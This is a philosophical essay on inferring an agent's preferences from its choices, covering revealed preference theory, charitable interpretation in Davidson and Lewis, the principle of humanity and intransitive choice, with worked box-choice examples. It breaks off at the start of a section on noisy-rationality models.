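# Inferring an agent's preferences from its choices: charitable interpretation and the ideal-conditions view

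## Why a choice alone does not show what an agent wants

Inferring an agent's preferences from its choices means working out what it wants from what it does. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses, usually a person but sometimes an animal, a firm or a machine. Economists make such inferences when they estimate how much shoppers value a product from what they buy, and people constantly make them about one another. Philosophers have asked what makes such an inference correct. The question has recently become relevant to AI, because researchers now try to infer the goals of language models from the text the models produce.

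A person who may keep one of two closed boxes, one red and one blue, reaches for the red. The same arm movement could have any of four explanations. The most obvious is that she prefers what is in the red box. She may instead want what is in the blue box and falsely believe it is in the red one. Her hand may have slipped. Or she may have had no preference and taken the red box only because she had to take one.

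### Preference, belief and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to the agent, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, whereas a word like "good" evaluates a single thing. A preference is therefore distinct from a choice. For example, someone can prefer summer to winter without ever being able to choose between them.

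Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse. An agent is indifferent between two options when it ranks them equal, so a small improvement to either would make it prefer that one. Two options are incomparable for an agent when it ranks neither above the other and does not rank them equal, so a small improvement to one need not make the agent prefer it. A person asked whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda may find the two incomparable. Logicians usually define preference, indifference and incomparability from one relation, "at least as good as". The agent prefers X to Y if X is at least as good as Y for it and Y is not at least as good as X. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent, and if neither is, the options are incomparable. Much of economics rules out incomparability by assuming that preferences are complete, meaning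 that of any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.

An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its preferences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of a man who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino. He prefers to have coffee, and he believes that the café has some and the office has none. If he lacked either the preference or the belief, the trip would make no sense. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, represents a belief as a probability between 0 and 1. It represents the agent's ranking of outcomes by numbers called utilities, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the agent gives it. In the simplest theory, a rational agent takes the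 option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose that one box holds an apple and the other an orange, and that the person knows this but cannot see which is where. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the apple's being in the red box, and let *u* stand for utility. Then:

EU(red) = *p* × *u*(apple) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(orange)

EU(blue) = (1 − *p*) × *u*(apple) + *p* × *u*(orange)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

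EU(red) − EU(blue) = (2*p* − 1) × (*u*(apple) − *u*(orange)).

The first factor depends only on what she believes and the second only on what she likes. Red comes out ahead when both factors are positive, and also when both are negative. Here are four people who all take the red box:

| | Probability that the apple is in the red box | Utility of apple | Utility of orange | Expected utility of red | Expected utility of blue |
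|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dev | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Ann wants the apple, Ben wants the orange, and each thinks the fruit they want is in the red box. Their tastes are opposite, but each box has the same expected utility for Ann as for Ben, so no number of choices between these boxes will distinguish them as long as the lids stay shut and their beliefs don't change. For Carla and Dev, the two boxes are tied, so when they take the red one they are merely picking, that is, taking one option without any reason to take it over the other. Carla's boxes are tied because she likes the two fruits equally, whereas Dev's are tied because he badly wants the apple but has no idea where it is.

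Ann's choices also don't determine her exact utilities, a milder ambiguity that Dietrich and List use as an illustration. An observer can multiply all of her utilities by a positive number, or add the same amount to each, without changing the choices that the theory predicts. Most economists reasonably don't worry about this, since the apple always has the highest utility. The ambiguity between Ann and Ben is more serious because it reverses the ranking.

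### Revealed preference theory

One response to the difficulty of separating beliefs from utilities is to do without both. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" in the theory of consumer behaviour by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". Earlier economists had explained purchases by the amount of pleasure that goods yield. Vilfredo Pareto had objected that nobody could measure such amounts accurately, and economists had come to rely only on how people rank goods. Samuelson wanted to stop treating even these rankings as hidden mental items and to define preference by choice.

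This programme did well technically. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* how Samuelson derived some of the standard restrictions on consumer demand from conditions on observable choice alone. Hendrik Houthakker obtained the rest in 1950 with a stronger condition, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. A programme meant to abolish utility thus ended up giving economists tools for estimating it. Most economists did not follow Samuelson in the more radical step of eliminating mental states, and it is doubtful how far he took that step himself. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews what Samuelson wrote as a doctoral student between 1936 and 1940 and rejects the label "behaviorist" for him.

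Samuelson's condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, states it roughly as follows. If an agent would in some circumstance choose X from a menu that also offers Y, then whenever it would choose Y from a menu that offers X, there is also some circumstance in which it would choose X from that same menu. For an agent who always makes one definite choice from each menu, this means that if it takes the red box when the blue is on offer, it will not take the blue from a larger selection that still includes the red. If an agent satisfies the axiom on every menu that can be formed from a finite set of options, then those options can be ranked so that the agent always chooses from the highest-ranked ones on the menu.

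Sensible people violate the axiom, even though it sounds like a minimal demand of good sense. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home at once. Adding cocaine to the menu has reversed the order of tea and home. The visitor's choice is reasonable because the offer revealed something about the friend. The axiom was meant to keep psychology out, but it holds only if the agent learns nothing new from the menu, and that depends on the agent's beliefs.

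As Rubinstein and Salant (2008) state in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, a person's choice of X when Y is available shows at most that X is at least as good as Y for her. Even if her choices are perfectly consistent, she may prefer X or be indifferent between the two. To establish that she strictly prefers a red box to a blue one, an observer would also need to know that she would never take the blue box when the red one was available. No record of actual choices can prove this, because it also concerns occasions that never arise. Repeated choices of the red box suggest a strict preference but don't prove it, because an indifferent person may take the red box a hundred times out of habit.

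Incomparability fares worse still. The simplest way to construct a ranking from choices is to count X as at least as good as Y whenever the agent chooses X from some menu containing Y. If the agent chooses from every menu, that definition delivers a complete ranking automatically, because a person who has to take one of two boxes always takes one. Someone who cannot compare apples with oranges at all will then appear in the data as preferring one of them, or as indifferent. The method has no way to record a third answer. (Sweetening one option slightly and watching what happens is a better test.)

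All this assumes that the observer and the agent see the same options, and they may not. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who receives two candidates' files, A and B, stacked in alphabetical order, and chooses A. An observer concludes that this person thinks A is the better candidate, but the chooser never opened the files and always takes the top one. The choice is systematic and would pass any consistency test run on alphabetical stacks. It reveals a preference of a kind, but not one about candidates. The person with the boxes might likewise be taking whichever box is on the left.

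### Patterns in choice or states of mind

Despite these difficulties, the idea that preferences *are* choices still has able defenders, whose position is more careful than Samuelson's slogan. Behaviourists hold that saying an agent prefers X to Y only describes a pattern in what it does or would choose. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind which, together with beliefs, causes choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, the best-known mentalist about economics, holds that preferences are total comparative evaluations, meaning rankings that take into account everything the agent considers relevant.

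The best case for behaviourism starts from how little anyone knows about what goes on inside a chooser. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that some choices come from long deliberation and others from habit or impulse, and that decision theory has worked well for rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. A theory that only describes patterns of choice covers all these cases. Her main argument uses an example in which she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate can easily explain this. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. In a formal model with just two options, "coffee" and "tea", her preferences would be contradictory. To make them consistent, the modeller has to describe the options much more finely, as coffee on a morning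 without a meeting, when there is enough left for the flatmate, and so on. But people seldom form attitudes to anything so specific. They choose on the basis of broader likings. A mentalist must therefore ascribe to Thoma evaluations that she probably never made. A behaviourist can record the pattern of her choices and use it to infer her broad likings.

Hausman replies that behaviour does not come so finely divided either. Observers see only that Thoma chooses coffee one day and tea the next, and a modeller who has recorded her choices for months will still be surprised when she has a sore throat and asks for tea. Treating preferences as fixed across contexts is a simplification for mentalists and behaviourists alike. Beck adds that mentalists need not investigate the mechanism behind choices. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by what it does and not by what it is made of, can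 leave the inner workings as open as Thoma does. He also considers an observer who sees her only on days without meetings. "Coffee above tea, always" then fits every observation, but it is wrong as an account of what produces her choices. A behaviourist can reply that the relevant pattern includes what she *would* choose before a meeting. That seems fair, but the observer then needs some grounds for saying what she would choose. A standing disposition to choose tea if she believed a meeting was coming also looks very much like what mentalists mean by a preference.

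The older objection, and the most important one for inferring preferences from choices, is that choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts this point and tries to contain it with what she calls a limited mentalism. On her view, the modeller should describe the options as the agent believes them to be, so that Sam chose avocado, and should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the choice. Preference can then remain a pattern of choice among options described in this way. Beck objects that the second requirement reintroduces information about motives, because the features that would change a choice are exactly the ones the agent cares about. Any option has so many features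 that it is hard to see how a behaviourist could do without this information.

Mentalists also object that a choice cannot explain itself. If preferring the red box just means choosing it, then "she took it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not cite a cause, and that fitting a single act into a wider pattern can also explain it. This reply saves some explanations, but it helps less with an example that Beck borrows from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Two neighbours, Tony and Vince, give no money towards a Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that the fair will not happen, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. A behaviourist can say that the two would act differently from each other if the other neighbours gave. But most people would have guessed this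 from Tony's regret before any neighbour gave, and it is unclear why regret should be evidence about a mere pattern of choices. On the mentalist view, it is evidence because Tony's regret and his refusal to give both come from what he wants and expects. Dietrich and List make the general point that a theory can be about something other than its evidence, as in archaeology, where the evidence consists of old pots but the theories are about how people lived.

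The mentalists seem to have the stronger argument about people, at least, but it is less clear whether they are right about agents that may have no mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups machines with plants and institutions, as things whose "preferences" are only reconstructions from behaviour, while a functionalist would ask whether something in the machine plays the role of a preference. An observer faces much the same practical task either way, because Thoma's behaviourism and Hausman's mentalism both require some account of what the agent believes before a choice can show what it prefers.

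The observer of the red box therefore faces two questions. The first is whether to attribute Ann's combination of beliefs and preferences or Ben's, since beliefs and preferences have to be attributed together. The best-known answer is the rule of charity, which favours attitudes that make the agent largely reasonable, but Ann and Ben are equally reasonable. The second question is which choices should count as evidence, since some people choose a box when its lid is open, while others choose in the dark, in a hurry, or because the box was on the left.

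## Charitable interpretation of behaviour

If we only require an interpretation to make the agent reasonable, we cannot distinguish Ann, who wants the apple, from Ben, who wants the orange. Philosophers have developed versions of charity that do better because they also use what the agent has seen and how it would have acted if it had seen something else. These versions came from work on a problem about translation.

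### From translation to interpretation

Suppose a linguist is learning a language that no outsider has spoken, and a speaker calmly says something that the linguist's draft dictionary translates as an obvious falsehood. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine advised suspecting an error in the dictionary, since such assertions are "likely to turn on hidden differences of language". English speakers follow the same maxim with one another. If someone answers a question with "yes and no", listeners assume that the question has two senses and don't take the answer as a contradiction.

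Quine offered this as advice to translators. Donald Davidson turned it into a condition for understanding anyone at all, as Ludwig recounts in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*. Davidson's starting point has the same structure as the problem of the boxes. An interpreter can often tell that a speaker holds a sentence true, but this depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, so there is one observation and two unknowns. Davidson therefore assumed that the speaker's beliefs about her surroundings are mostly true. If she assents to a sentence when a rabbit is in front of her, and dissents when there isn't one, the interpreter may conclude that she believes a rabbit is there and that her sentence means that a rabbit is there.

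Davidson later distinguished two principles within charity. Under the Principle of Coherence, the interpreter should find the speaker largely rational, and under the Principle of Correspondence, the interpreter should find her beliefs largely true. Ludwig thinks the case for Coherence is good. Nobody can believe that there is a gun in the desk drawer without believing a great deal about guns, desks and drawers, so beliefs come only in connected groups. If we imagine an agent's attitudes becoming less and less coherent, we eventually lose any reason to think it has attitudes at all. An agent can therefore be irrational only in some places, within a set of attitudes that mostly makes sense.

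The case for Correspondence is weaker. Davidson argued that language is by nature a means of communication, so public evidence must be enough to recover what people mean, and it would not be enough unless their beliefs were mostly true. Ludwig replies that language could serve communication if people with similar beliefs could interpret one another, even if some possible interpreters could not understand some possible speakers. Someone systematically deceived by a demon could also reason flawlessly and still be wrong about nearly everything around her. Real interpreters also know that the people they meet have bodies and surroundings much like their own, and they can guess from this what those people are likely to be thinking.

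Daniel Dennett uses charitable interpretation to predict behaviour. We could not hope to work out from the physics of a colleague's body where she will be at noon tomorrow, but we can easily predict it if we know that she intends to meet us for lunch. In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what such an agent would do. This requires no view about what the thing is made of, so people can also try it on language models. Dennett's standard of rationality was high. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, quote him as assuming an "optimal design relative to a goal", and as presuming that the agent has the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses, needs and past.

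### Truth, rationality and intelligibility

People use the name "charity" for at least three rules, which can lead to opposite conclusions about what someone wants. The first is to interpret the agent so as to maximise the truth of its beliefs, the second to maximise its rationality, and the third to maximise its intelligibility. Maximising intelligibility means favouring attitudes that would make sense in someone with the agent's history. Richard Grandy proposed this third rule in 1973, calling it the "principle of humanity". He asked interpreters to make the relations between a person's beliefs, her desires and the world as similar as possible to those in the interpreter's own case.

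Suppose that a red box has a picture of an apple on its lid and a blue box has a picture of an orange, but a prankster has swapped the contents. A woman looks at the lids and takes the red box. An interpreter who maximises rationality will say that she trusted the picture, as anyone sensible would, and wanted the apple. An interpreter who maximises true belief must say that she knew the red box held the orange, and conclude that she wanted the orange. That is absurd, since she had no way of knowing about the swap.

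Suppose there is also a long notice on the wall from which a patient reader could deduce the swap. A perfectly rational person would work it out, so an interpreter who maximises rationality would have to switch to saying that she wanted the orange. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity would consider how people treat long notices and conclude that she probably glanced at the pictures, ignored the wall and wanted the apple. The principle of humanity gives the most believable answer in both cases because it lets the interpreter attribute ordinary mistakes.

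### Lewis's account of Karl

The American philosopher David Lewis worked out the most systematic account of how such rules fit together. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. This includes how every part of him moves, what light and sound reach him, his whole physical history, and how he would have moved if things had gone differently. The interpreter starts out knowing nothing about Karl's beliefs, desires or the meanings of his words.

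Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts about Karl determine the mental ones, and he used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question. He was not proposing a method for psychologists. A real observer sees only a few choices and knows little about the chooser's past, but Lewis's account is still useful because it describes the conditions a correct answer would have to meet.

Lewis takes his constraints from common-sense platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to experience and action. He lists six principles, four of which concern language. The two that matter most for preferences are the Principle of Charity and the Rationalization Principle. In the procedure he favours, the interpreter first uses these two to attribute all of Karl's beliefs and desires, treating his speech as more behaviour to be explained, and only then assigns meanings to his words. Davidson works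 in the opposite order, starting from the sentences a speaker holds true. Lewis's order also means the procedure could work for an agent that never speaks.

Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have. She has to judge what these are by her own standards, and Lewis asks whether it would be better to use an opinion we don't hold. He prefers a version of the principle that allows for Karl's different life to a crude one that gives Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever possible. In Lewis's version, there must be a common inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to belief, that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we attribute to him. There must also be a common set of basic values, things wanted for their own sake, that would yield roughly our desires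 given our beliefs and roughly Karl's desires given his. For instance, if Karl refuses a glass of water that we would happily drink, he may value his life as we do but have heard that someone poisoned the well.

The word "roughly" matters because upbringing can also change a person's reasoning and basic values. Karl may never have learned to avoid hasty generalisations, and he may have learned to like raw eel.

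Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis states this in terms of expected utility. If the ways Karl could behave at a given moment are listed so that exactly one of them occurs, the one that occurs should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest, according to the beliefs and desires attributed to him. Lewis uses "behaviour" to mean bare movement, such as Karl's fingers moving along a certain path. Signing a cheque does not count, because describing the movement that way already involves a claim about his intentions.

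Rationalization alone rules out none of the four people who took the red box. To narrow them down, charitable interpretation also uses what the chooser has seen. If she watched somebody put the apple in the red box, then by the common inductive method she strongly believes it is there, so she is Ann. If she watched the orange go in, she is Ben. If she saw nothing and reasons as we do, she would think either fruit equally likely to be there. The factor (2*p* − 1) in the earlier formula is then zero, so taking the red box is compatible with any taste in fruit.

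Lewis accepted that some attitudes may be indeterminate. When no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief might be an example. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy all the constraints perfectly and still differ about what Karl believes and wants. He wrote that if anybody proved they could, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He offered no argument for this view, which he called a credo.

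### The formula for fit

In 1983 Lewis gave a more exact statement of how attitudes relate to behaviour, which Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs. Let *P* be a function that gives a probability to every possible world, meaning every complete way things might be. *P* represents what the agent is disposed to believe on any evidence it might receive. Let *U* be a function that gives each world a number for how desirable the agent finds it, so that *U* represents the agent's basic values. When the agent receives evidence *e*, it updates *P* by conditionalisation: it rules out the worlds that conflict with *e* and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1. The value of an act *b* after evidence *e* is then

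V(*b* | *e*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *e* and *b*) × *U*(*w*),

where the sum runs over all worlds *w*. *P* and *U* fit the agent if, for every possible body of evidence *e*, the act that the agent would perform after receiving *e* has a value at least as high as any alternative.

The important words are "for every possible body of evidence". To see what difference they make, suppose that someone watched the boxes being filled and may tell the chooser where the apple is. This witness is right nine times out of ten, wherever the apple is, and all four choosers know it. Ann begins with a probability of 0.8 that the apple is in the red box. If the witness says it is in the blue one, her new probability for red is

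(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

Red is now worth about 3.1 to her and blue about 6.9, so she switches to blue. The same calculation gives the results below for the others, listing first the probability that the apple is in the red box and then the choice.

| | No report | Witness says "red" | Witness says "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (wants the apple) | 0.80, takes red | 0.97, takes red | 0.31, takes blue |
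| Ben (wants the orange) | 0.20, takes red | 0.69, takes blue | 0.03, takes red |
| Carla (likes both equally) | 0.80, takes either | 0.97, takes either | 0.31, takes either |
| Dev (wants the apple) | 0.50, takes either | 0.90, takes red | 0.10, takes blue |

Ann and Ben react to the witness in opposite ways, Dev begins to care which box he gets, and Carla remains indifferent. An interpretation that gives Ann Ben's tastes and beliefs doesn't fit her, even if no witness ever turns up, because it wrongly predicts what she would do if one did.

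### What fit leaves open

Fit still allows some very strange interpretations. Eve, for example, wants the orange as much as Ann wants the apple, and thinks there is a 0.8 probability that it is in the red box. She also thinks that the witness is *wrong* nine times out of ten. When the witness says that the apple is in the blue box, Eve takes this as evidence that the orange is there. Her probability that the orange is in the red box falls to 0.31, and she switches to blue. Her choice and the value she puts on each box match Ann's in every column of the table.

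Letting Eve look inside the boxes would not settle the matter, because we can extend the interpretation by supposing that she takes the look and taste of an apple as sure signs of an orange. In general, we can pair each world *w* with a world *w*\* in which the agent has the same experiences and does the same things but the apple and the orange have changed places, and then define *P*\*(*w*) = *P*(*w*\*) and *U*\*(*w*) = *U*(*w*\*). The swap doesn't change the evidence or the acts, so every value V(*b* | *e*) stays the same. So if *P* and *U* fit an agent, *P*\* and *U*\* fit it equally well, even though they reverse its preference between apples and oranges.

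Lewis concluded that fit leaves the content of attitudes badly underdetermined, and he added "principles of humanity". Under these principles, we presume that an agent has attitudes we would consider reasonable in someone who has lived the agent's life. Eve's beliefs fail this test because nothing in an ordinary life would teach a person that well-placed witnesses are nearly always wrong, or that oranges look and taste like apples.

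Some of these presumptions concern basic desires. Lewis thought that a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible. Suppose a woman carefully carries a saucer of mud home. Her behaviour would fit a desire for mud for its own sake. It would also fit her being a potter testing a new clay, or thinking that mud will cure her rash, and the principle of humanity favours explanations of this sort. Other presumptions concern which hypotheses a person finds plausible before seeing any evidence. Lewis also wanted to exclude attitudes whose contents are too contrived, such as a desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

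All these presumptions can be overridden, and Elliott emphasises that they mainly serve to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. They do not help distinguish Ann from Ben, since liking apples and liking oranges are both ordinary. For that, an observer needs to know how the two would respond to evidence. Only the principle of humanity can distinguish Ann from Eve. There is a formal proof that simplicity does not pick out the right preferences, so the more neutral rule "prefer the simplest interpretation" cannot replace the principle of humanity.

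### Near-enough rationality

Elliott argues convincingly that Lewis did not take the correct interpretation to be the one that makes the agent as rational as possible, though many philosophers have read him that way. Lewis did sometimes write that an agent's attitudes are those that "best rationalise" its behaviour, but he judged what was best by everyday psychology, which predicts that people will make mistakes. In 1994 he described everyday psychology as a theory of "imperfect, near-enough rationality". On this view an interpretation can make an agent *too* rational. Someone who always takes the left-hand box might have an ingenious theory about where people put the better fruit, which would make his choices perfectly rational, but he is much more likely to be acting out of habit.

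Elliott also objects to a common picture on which charity and rationalisation are independent tests, one comparing Karl's beliefs with the evidence he has received and the other comparing his attitudes with what he has done. Neither test would take into account what Karl would have done if he had received different evidence. Karl might be afraid of clowns because he is disposed to run away from red noses and silly shoes, even though no circus ever comes to his town and his actual choices never show the fear. A complete record of an agent's actions could therefore leave out facts about what it wants.

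Asking what an agent would choose from a shorter menu is an unreliable way to fill such gaps, because learning that an option is unavailable can change what he expects from the others. On a common version of revealed preference theory, an agent prefers one option to another if he would choose it when only those two were available. In Elliott's counterexample, Karl is cycling towards another cyclist who is on the wrong side of the path. His first choice is to change lanes, his second is to carry on and let the other rider go around him, and his last is to stop. If he could not change lanes, he would have to find that out before he acted differently. He might well then suppose that the other rider couldn't change lanes either, and stop. His choice from the shorter menu would then reverse his actual ranking of carrying on and stopping. The visitor who went home when the friend offered cocaine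 is a similar case.

Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, says his earlier article was too individualistic because it tried to interpret Karl without considering other people. He compares Karl to a defective pocket calculator. In normal calculators of that model, a certain hardware state stores a particular number. In the defective one, the state has different effects, but we would still say the number is in its memory, because that is what the state means in calculators of that kind. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most humans, even if he never acts on it. An observer with one puzzling chooser should therefore find out how similar choosers behave. This is harder if the agent is the only one of its kind, or if nobody is sure which kind it belongs to. Lewis accepts that attitudes may then be indeterminate.

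### Mistakes in reasoning

Psychologists have found many situations in which people reason badly. Thagard and Nisbett describe an experiment about two hospitals, one with about 15 births a day and the other with about 45. Subjects thought an unusual proportion of boys was equally likely at either. But if boys and girls are equally likely, boys will make up more than 60 per cent of births on about 15 per cent of days at the small hospital and about 7 per cent of days at the large one. In another study, people predicted extremely high grades for a student with a very good sense of humour, as they did for one with very high intelligence test scores. If people regularly make such errors, an interpreter who insists on finding them rational will misdescribe them.

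Ludwig replies that the experiments presuppose charity. To say that a subject answered the question about the hospitals wrongly, the psychologist must assume that she understood it, wanted to answer it and believed her answer. Assuming all this means finding her largely reasonable. Apparent errors can also come from misunderstandings. In the four-card selection task, the cards show E, C, 5 and 4, and subjects must choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right cards are E and 4, but many people turn E and 5. Ludwig suggests that they take the rule to mean also that a card with an odd number has a vowel on the other side, much as we would take a card cheat's "if it has this mark on the back, it's an ace" to mean also that every ace has the mark.

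This reply protects the claim that people are *largely* rational, but Thagard and Nisbett do not really deny that and are arguing against a stricter claim. They distinguish five strengths of charity, from merely not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting anyone as irrational. They recommend the middle one, which lets us judge people irrational only when we have an empirically supported account of what they are doing instead. This is compatible with Lewis's near-enough rationality but not with Dennett's assumption of optimal design.

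Thagard and Nisbett concede that the case for charity is stronger for choices than for inferences, because some background belief or desire would nearly always justify a strange choice. But this also makes charity easy to abuse. Defenders of bettors who lose money in experiments often say that the bettors must be maximising amusement or self-esteem, and Thagard and Nisbett see no reason to believe this without independent evidence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had proposed instead that people multiply values by "decision weights" that differ systematically from probabilities. Suppose someone pays £2 for a 1 per cent chance of £100, which is worth £1 on average. An interpreter who assumes that she maximises expected utility will have to credit her with a taste for gambling or an unusual attitude to money. But if she treats a 1 per cent chance as though it were 5 per cent, her taste for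 money may be ordinary, and the interpreter's excessive charity about how she decides may have led to a mistake about what she wants.

### Whether charity is empty

If an interpreter can always find some set of attitudes that makes a choice rational, then calling the choice rational is uninformative. Piper (2013) develops this objection in detail in *Rationality and the structure of the self*. Her example is Cyril, who chooses F over G, then G over H, and then H over F. These choices seem to violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers F to G and G to H must also prefer F to H. But a charitable interpreter can say that Cyril changed his mind before the last choice and now ranks H above G and G above F, so his preferences are consistent at every moment. Piper points out that the same excuse is available for any cycle of choices, so no behaviour could show that someone's preferences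 are intransitive. She argues against Lewis in particular that anything done by Karl, the agent being interpreted, would trivially confirm both Charity and Rationalization.

The psychologist Ward Edwards had considered this argument in 1954 and dismissed it as a quibble. He wrote that choice experiments would be meaningless unless we assumed that tastes stay constant during the experiment. This explains why experimenters would like the assumption to be true, but gives them no reason to believe it. A better reply came from Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who treated choices as evidence of a lasting disposition. On their view, a cycle is some evidence of irrational preferences, and learning that the person had changed his mind would weaken that evidence. Piper answers that someone who changes his mind after every choice has a series of momentarily rational rankings, so a change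 of mind can still excuse the cycle.

Cyril's preferences may have changed, but an observer can test this explanation. If he now prefers H to G, he should take H when somebody offers him those two again. Indifference could also explain his choices, since a person who ranks F, G and H equal may choose among them in a circle. But an indifferent person would have no reason to pay for a swap. Someone with truly cyclical preferences would pay a penny to exchange G for F, another to exchange F for H, and another to exchange H for G, and would end up where he started with three pennies fewer.

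The frequency of each choice provides a further test. Suppose that Cyril's taste changes from day to day, and that he has each of three transitive rankings equally often: F above G above H, G above H above F, and H above F above G. Over many days, he will choose F over G, G over H, and H over F two-thirds of the time each, so his majority choices form a cycle. *Transitivity of preferences* reviews data from more than 20 studies of intransitive choice in people and animals with such possibilities in mind, and concludes that there is still no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. This supports Piper's point that cycles are easy to excuse, but changes of taste cannot excuse every pattern of choices. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the choices "F over G", "G over H" and "H over F", so on this account the three proportions cannot add up to more than 2. If Cyril made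 each choice nine times out of ten, they would add up to 2.7. Changes of taste could explain that only if his taste depended on which pair he was looking at.

An interpreter could still say that it does. But humanity counts against this, because we would not expect anybody's history to produce a taste that reverses itself whenever the menu changes, and always in the way needed to save consistency. Lewis's formula is even stricter, since it keeps *U* fixed and lets only beliefs change with the evidence. That is too strict for real people, whose basic desires do change, and Lewis acknowledged that the formula was oversimplified in this respect. The emptiness objection therefore seems right about the Rationalization Principle applied to one choice at a time. It is much less convincing when an interpreter has to explain many choices with the same attitudes and justify each change in them by something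 that happened to the agent.

Piper also makes the opposite complaint. She thinks neurosis, impulsiveness and weakness of will show that most people do not maximise utility, and that qualifying the principle that they do in order to make it true leaves it with almost no content. She proposes distinguishing a genuine preference from the choices, made at particular times, that express it. This is close to the mentalist view of preference, and a defender of Lewis could accept it.

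### How much consistency rationality requires

Interpreters who agree to find people "largely rational" may still disagree about what that requires. Even whether someone's preferences are transitive depends on which outcomes count as different. Perhaps Cyril cares about what he gives up, so that getting F when he could have had G is a different outcome for him from getting F when he could have had H. If the two are counted separately, his choices contain no cycle. The philosopher John Broome argued in 1991 that transitivity excludes nothing unless rationality also limits which differences between outcomes a person may care about. If he is right, an interpreter needs some view about what it is reasonable to want before she can tell whether someone is consistent.

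The standard for beliefs is no clearer. Thagard and Nisbett cite reports that the Nuer, a people of East Africa, affirm that swamp light is spirit but deny that spirit is swamp light. They also cite Hegel, who meant to challenge the principle of contradiction when he wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. They think we should sometimes take such statements at face value. Every sentence follows logically from a contradiction, but someone who believes a contradiction need not believe everything, because nobody draws all the consequences of what they believe, and people may keep a contradiction in one part of their thinking without letting it affect the rest. Ludwig also allows for inconsistencies, especially hidden ones. Gottlob Frege, for example, was not irrational for failing to notice that his axioms for arithmetic were inconsistent.

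Christopher Cherniak and Stephen Stich went further and imagined people who find our hardest inferences easy and our easiest ones hard. If such people are possible, an interpreter cannot count on any fixed core of reasoning. Ludwig doubts that they are possible, because the hard inferences involve the same concepts as the easy ones, and we would hardly say that somebody had the concept "and" if she could not infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet". This seems right for the simplest inferences, but it lets an interpreter assume only a small core of logic and nothing about the agent's tastes.

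To infer an agent's tastes, the interpreter has to assume that other people want roughly what she would want in their place. Piper thinks that this assumption works mainly within small, insulated communities, and that even people in neighbouring voting districts may differ too much in their values for it to work. Lewis allowed for the effects of upbringing but could not say how large they are. The principle of humanity therefore helps less the more an agent's upbringing differs from the interpreter's.

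A weaker standard of rationality also makes it harder to infer beliefs and desires from preferences. Decision theorists have proved representation theorems, which show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, only one probability function and essentially one utility function can account for them. Such an agent's preferences among gambles would be enough to reveal both its beliefs and its desires. But as Elliott points out, the conditions are stronger than consistency with expected utility theory requires, and real people don't meet them. Once we relax them, several combinations of belief and desire will usually account for the same preferences. An interpreter who assumes ideal rationality therefore gets a definite answer, but it may be false of the person she is interpreting. If she assumes only near-enough rationality, she will often have to find out what that person has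 seen, heard and learned before she gets a definite answer.

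## Statistical models of nearly rational choice

Lewis's Rationalization Principle does not allow for mistakes, which real people make. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists usually relax it by assuming that an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. This assumption, called noisy rationality, can be written as a single formula, so a computer can infer the agent's preferences from its choices.

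### The noisy-rationality formula

The model gives each option *a* the probability

P(*a*) = exp(β × EU(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × EU(*b*)),

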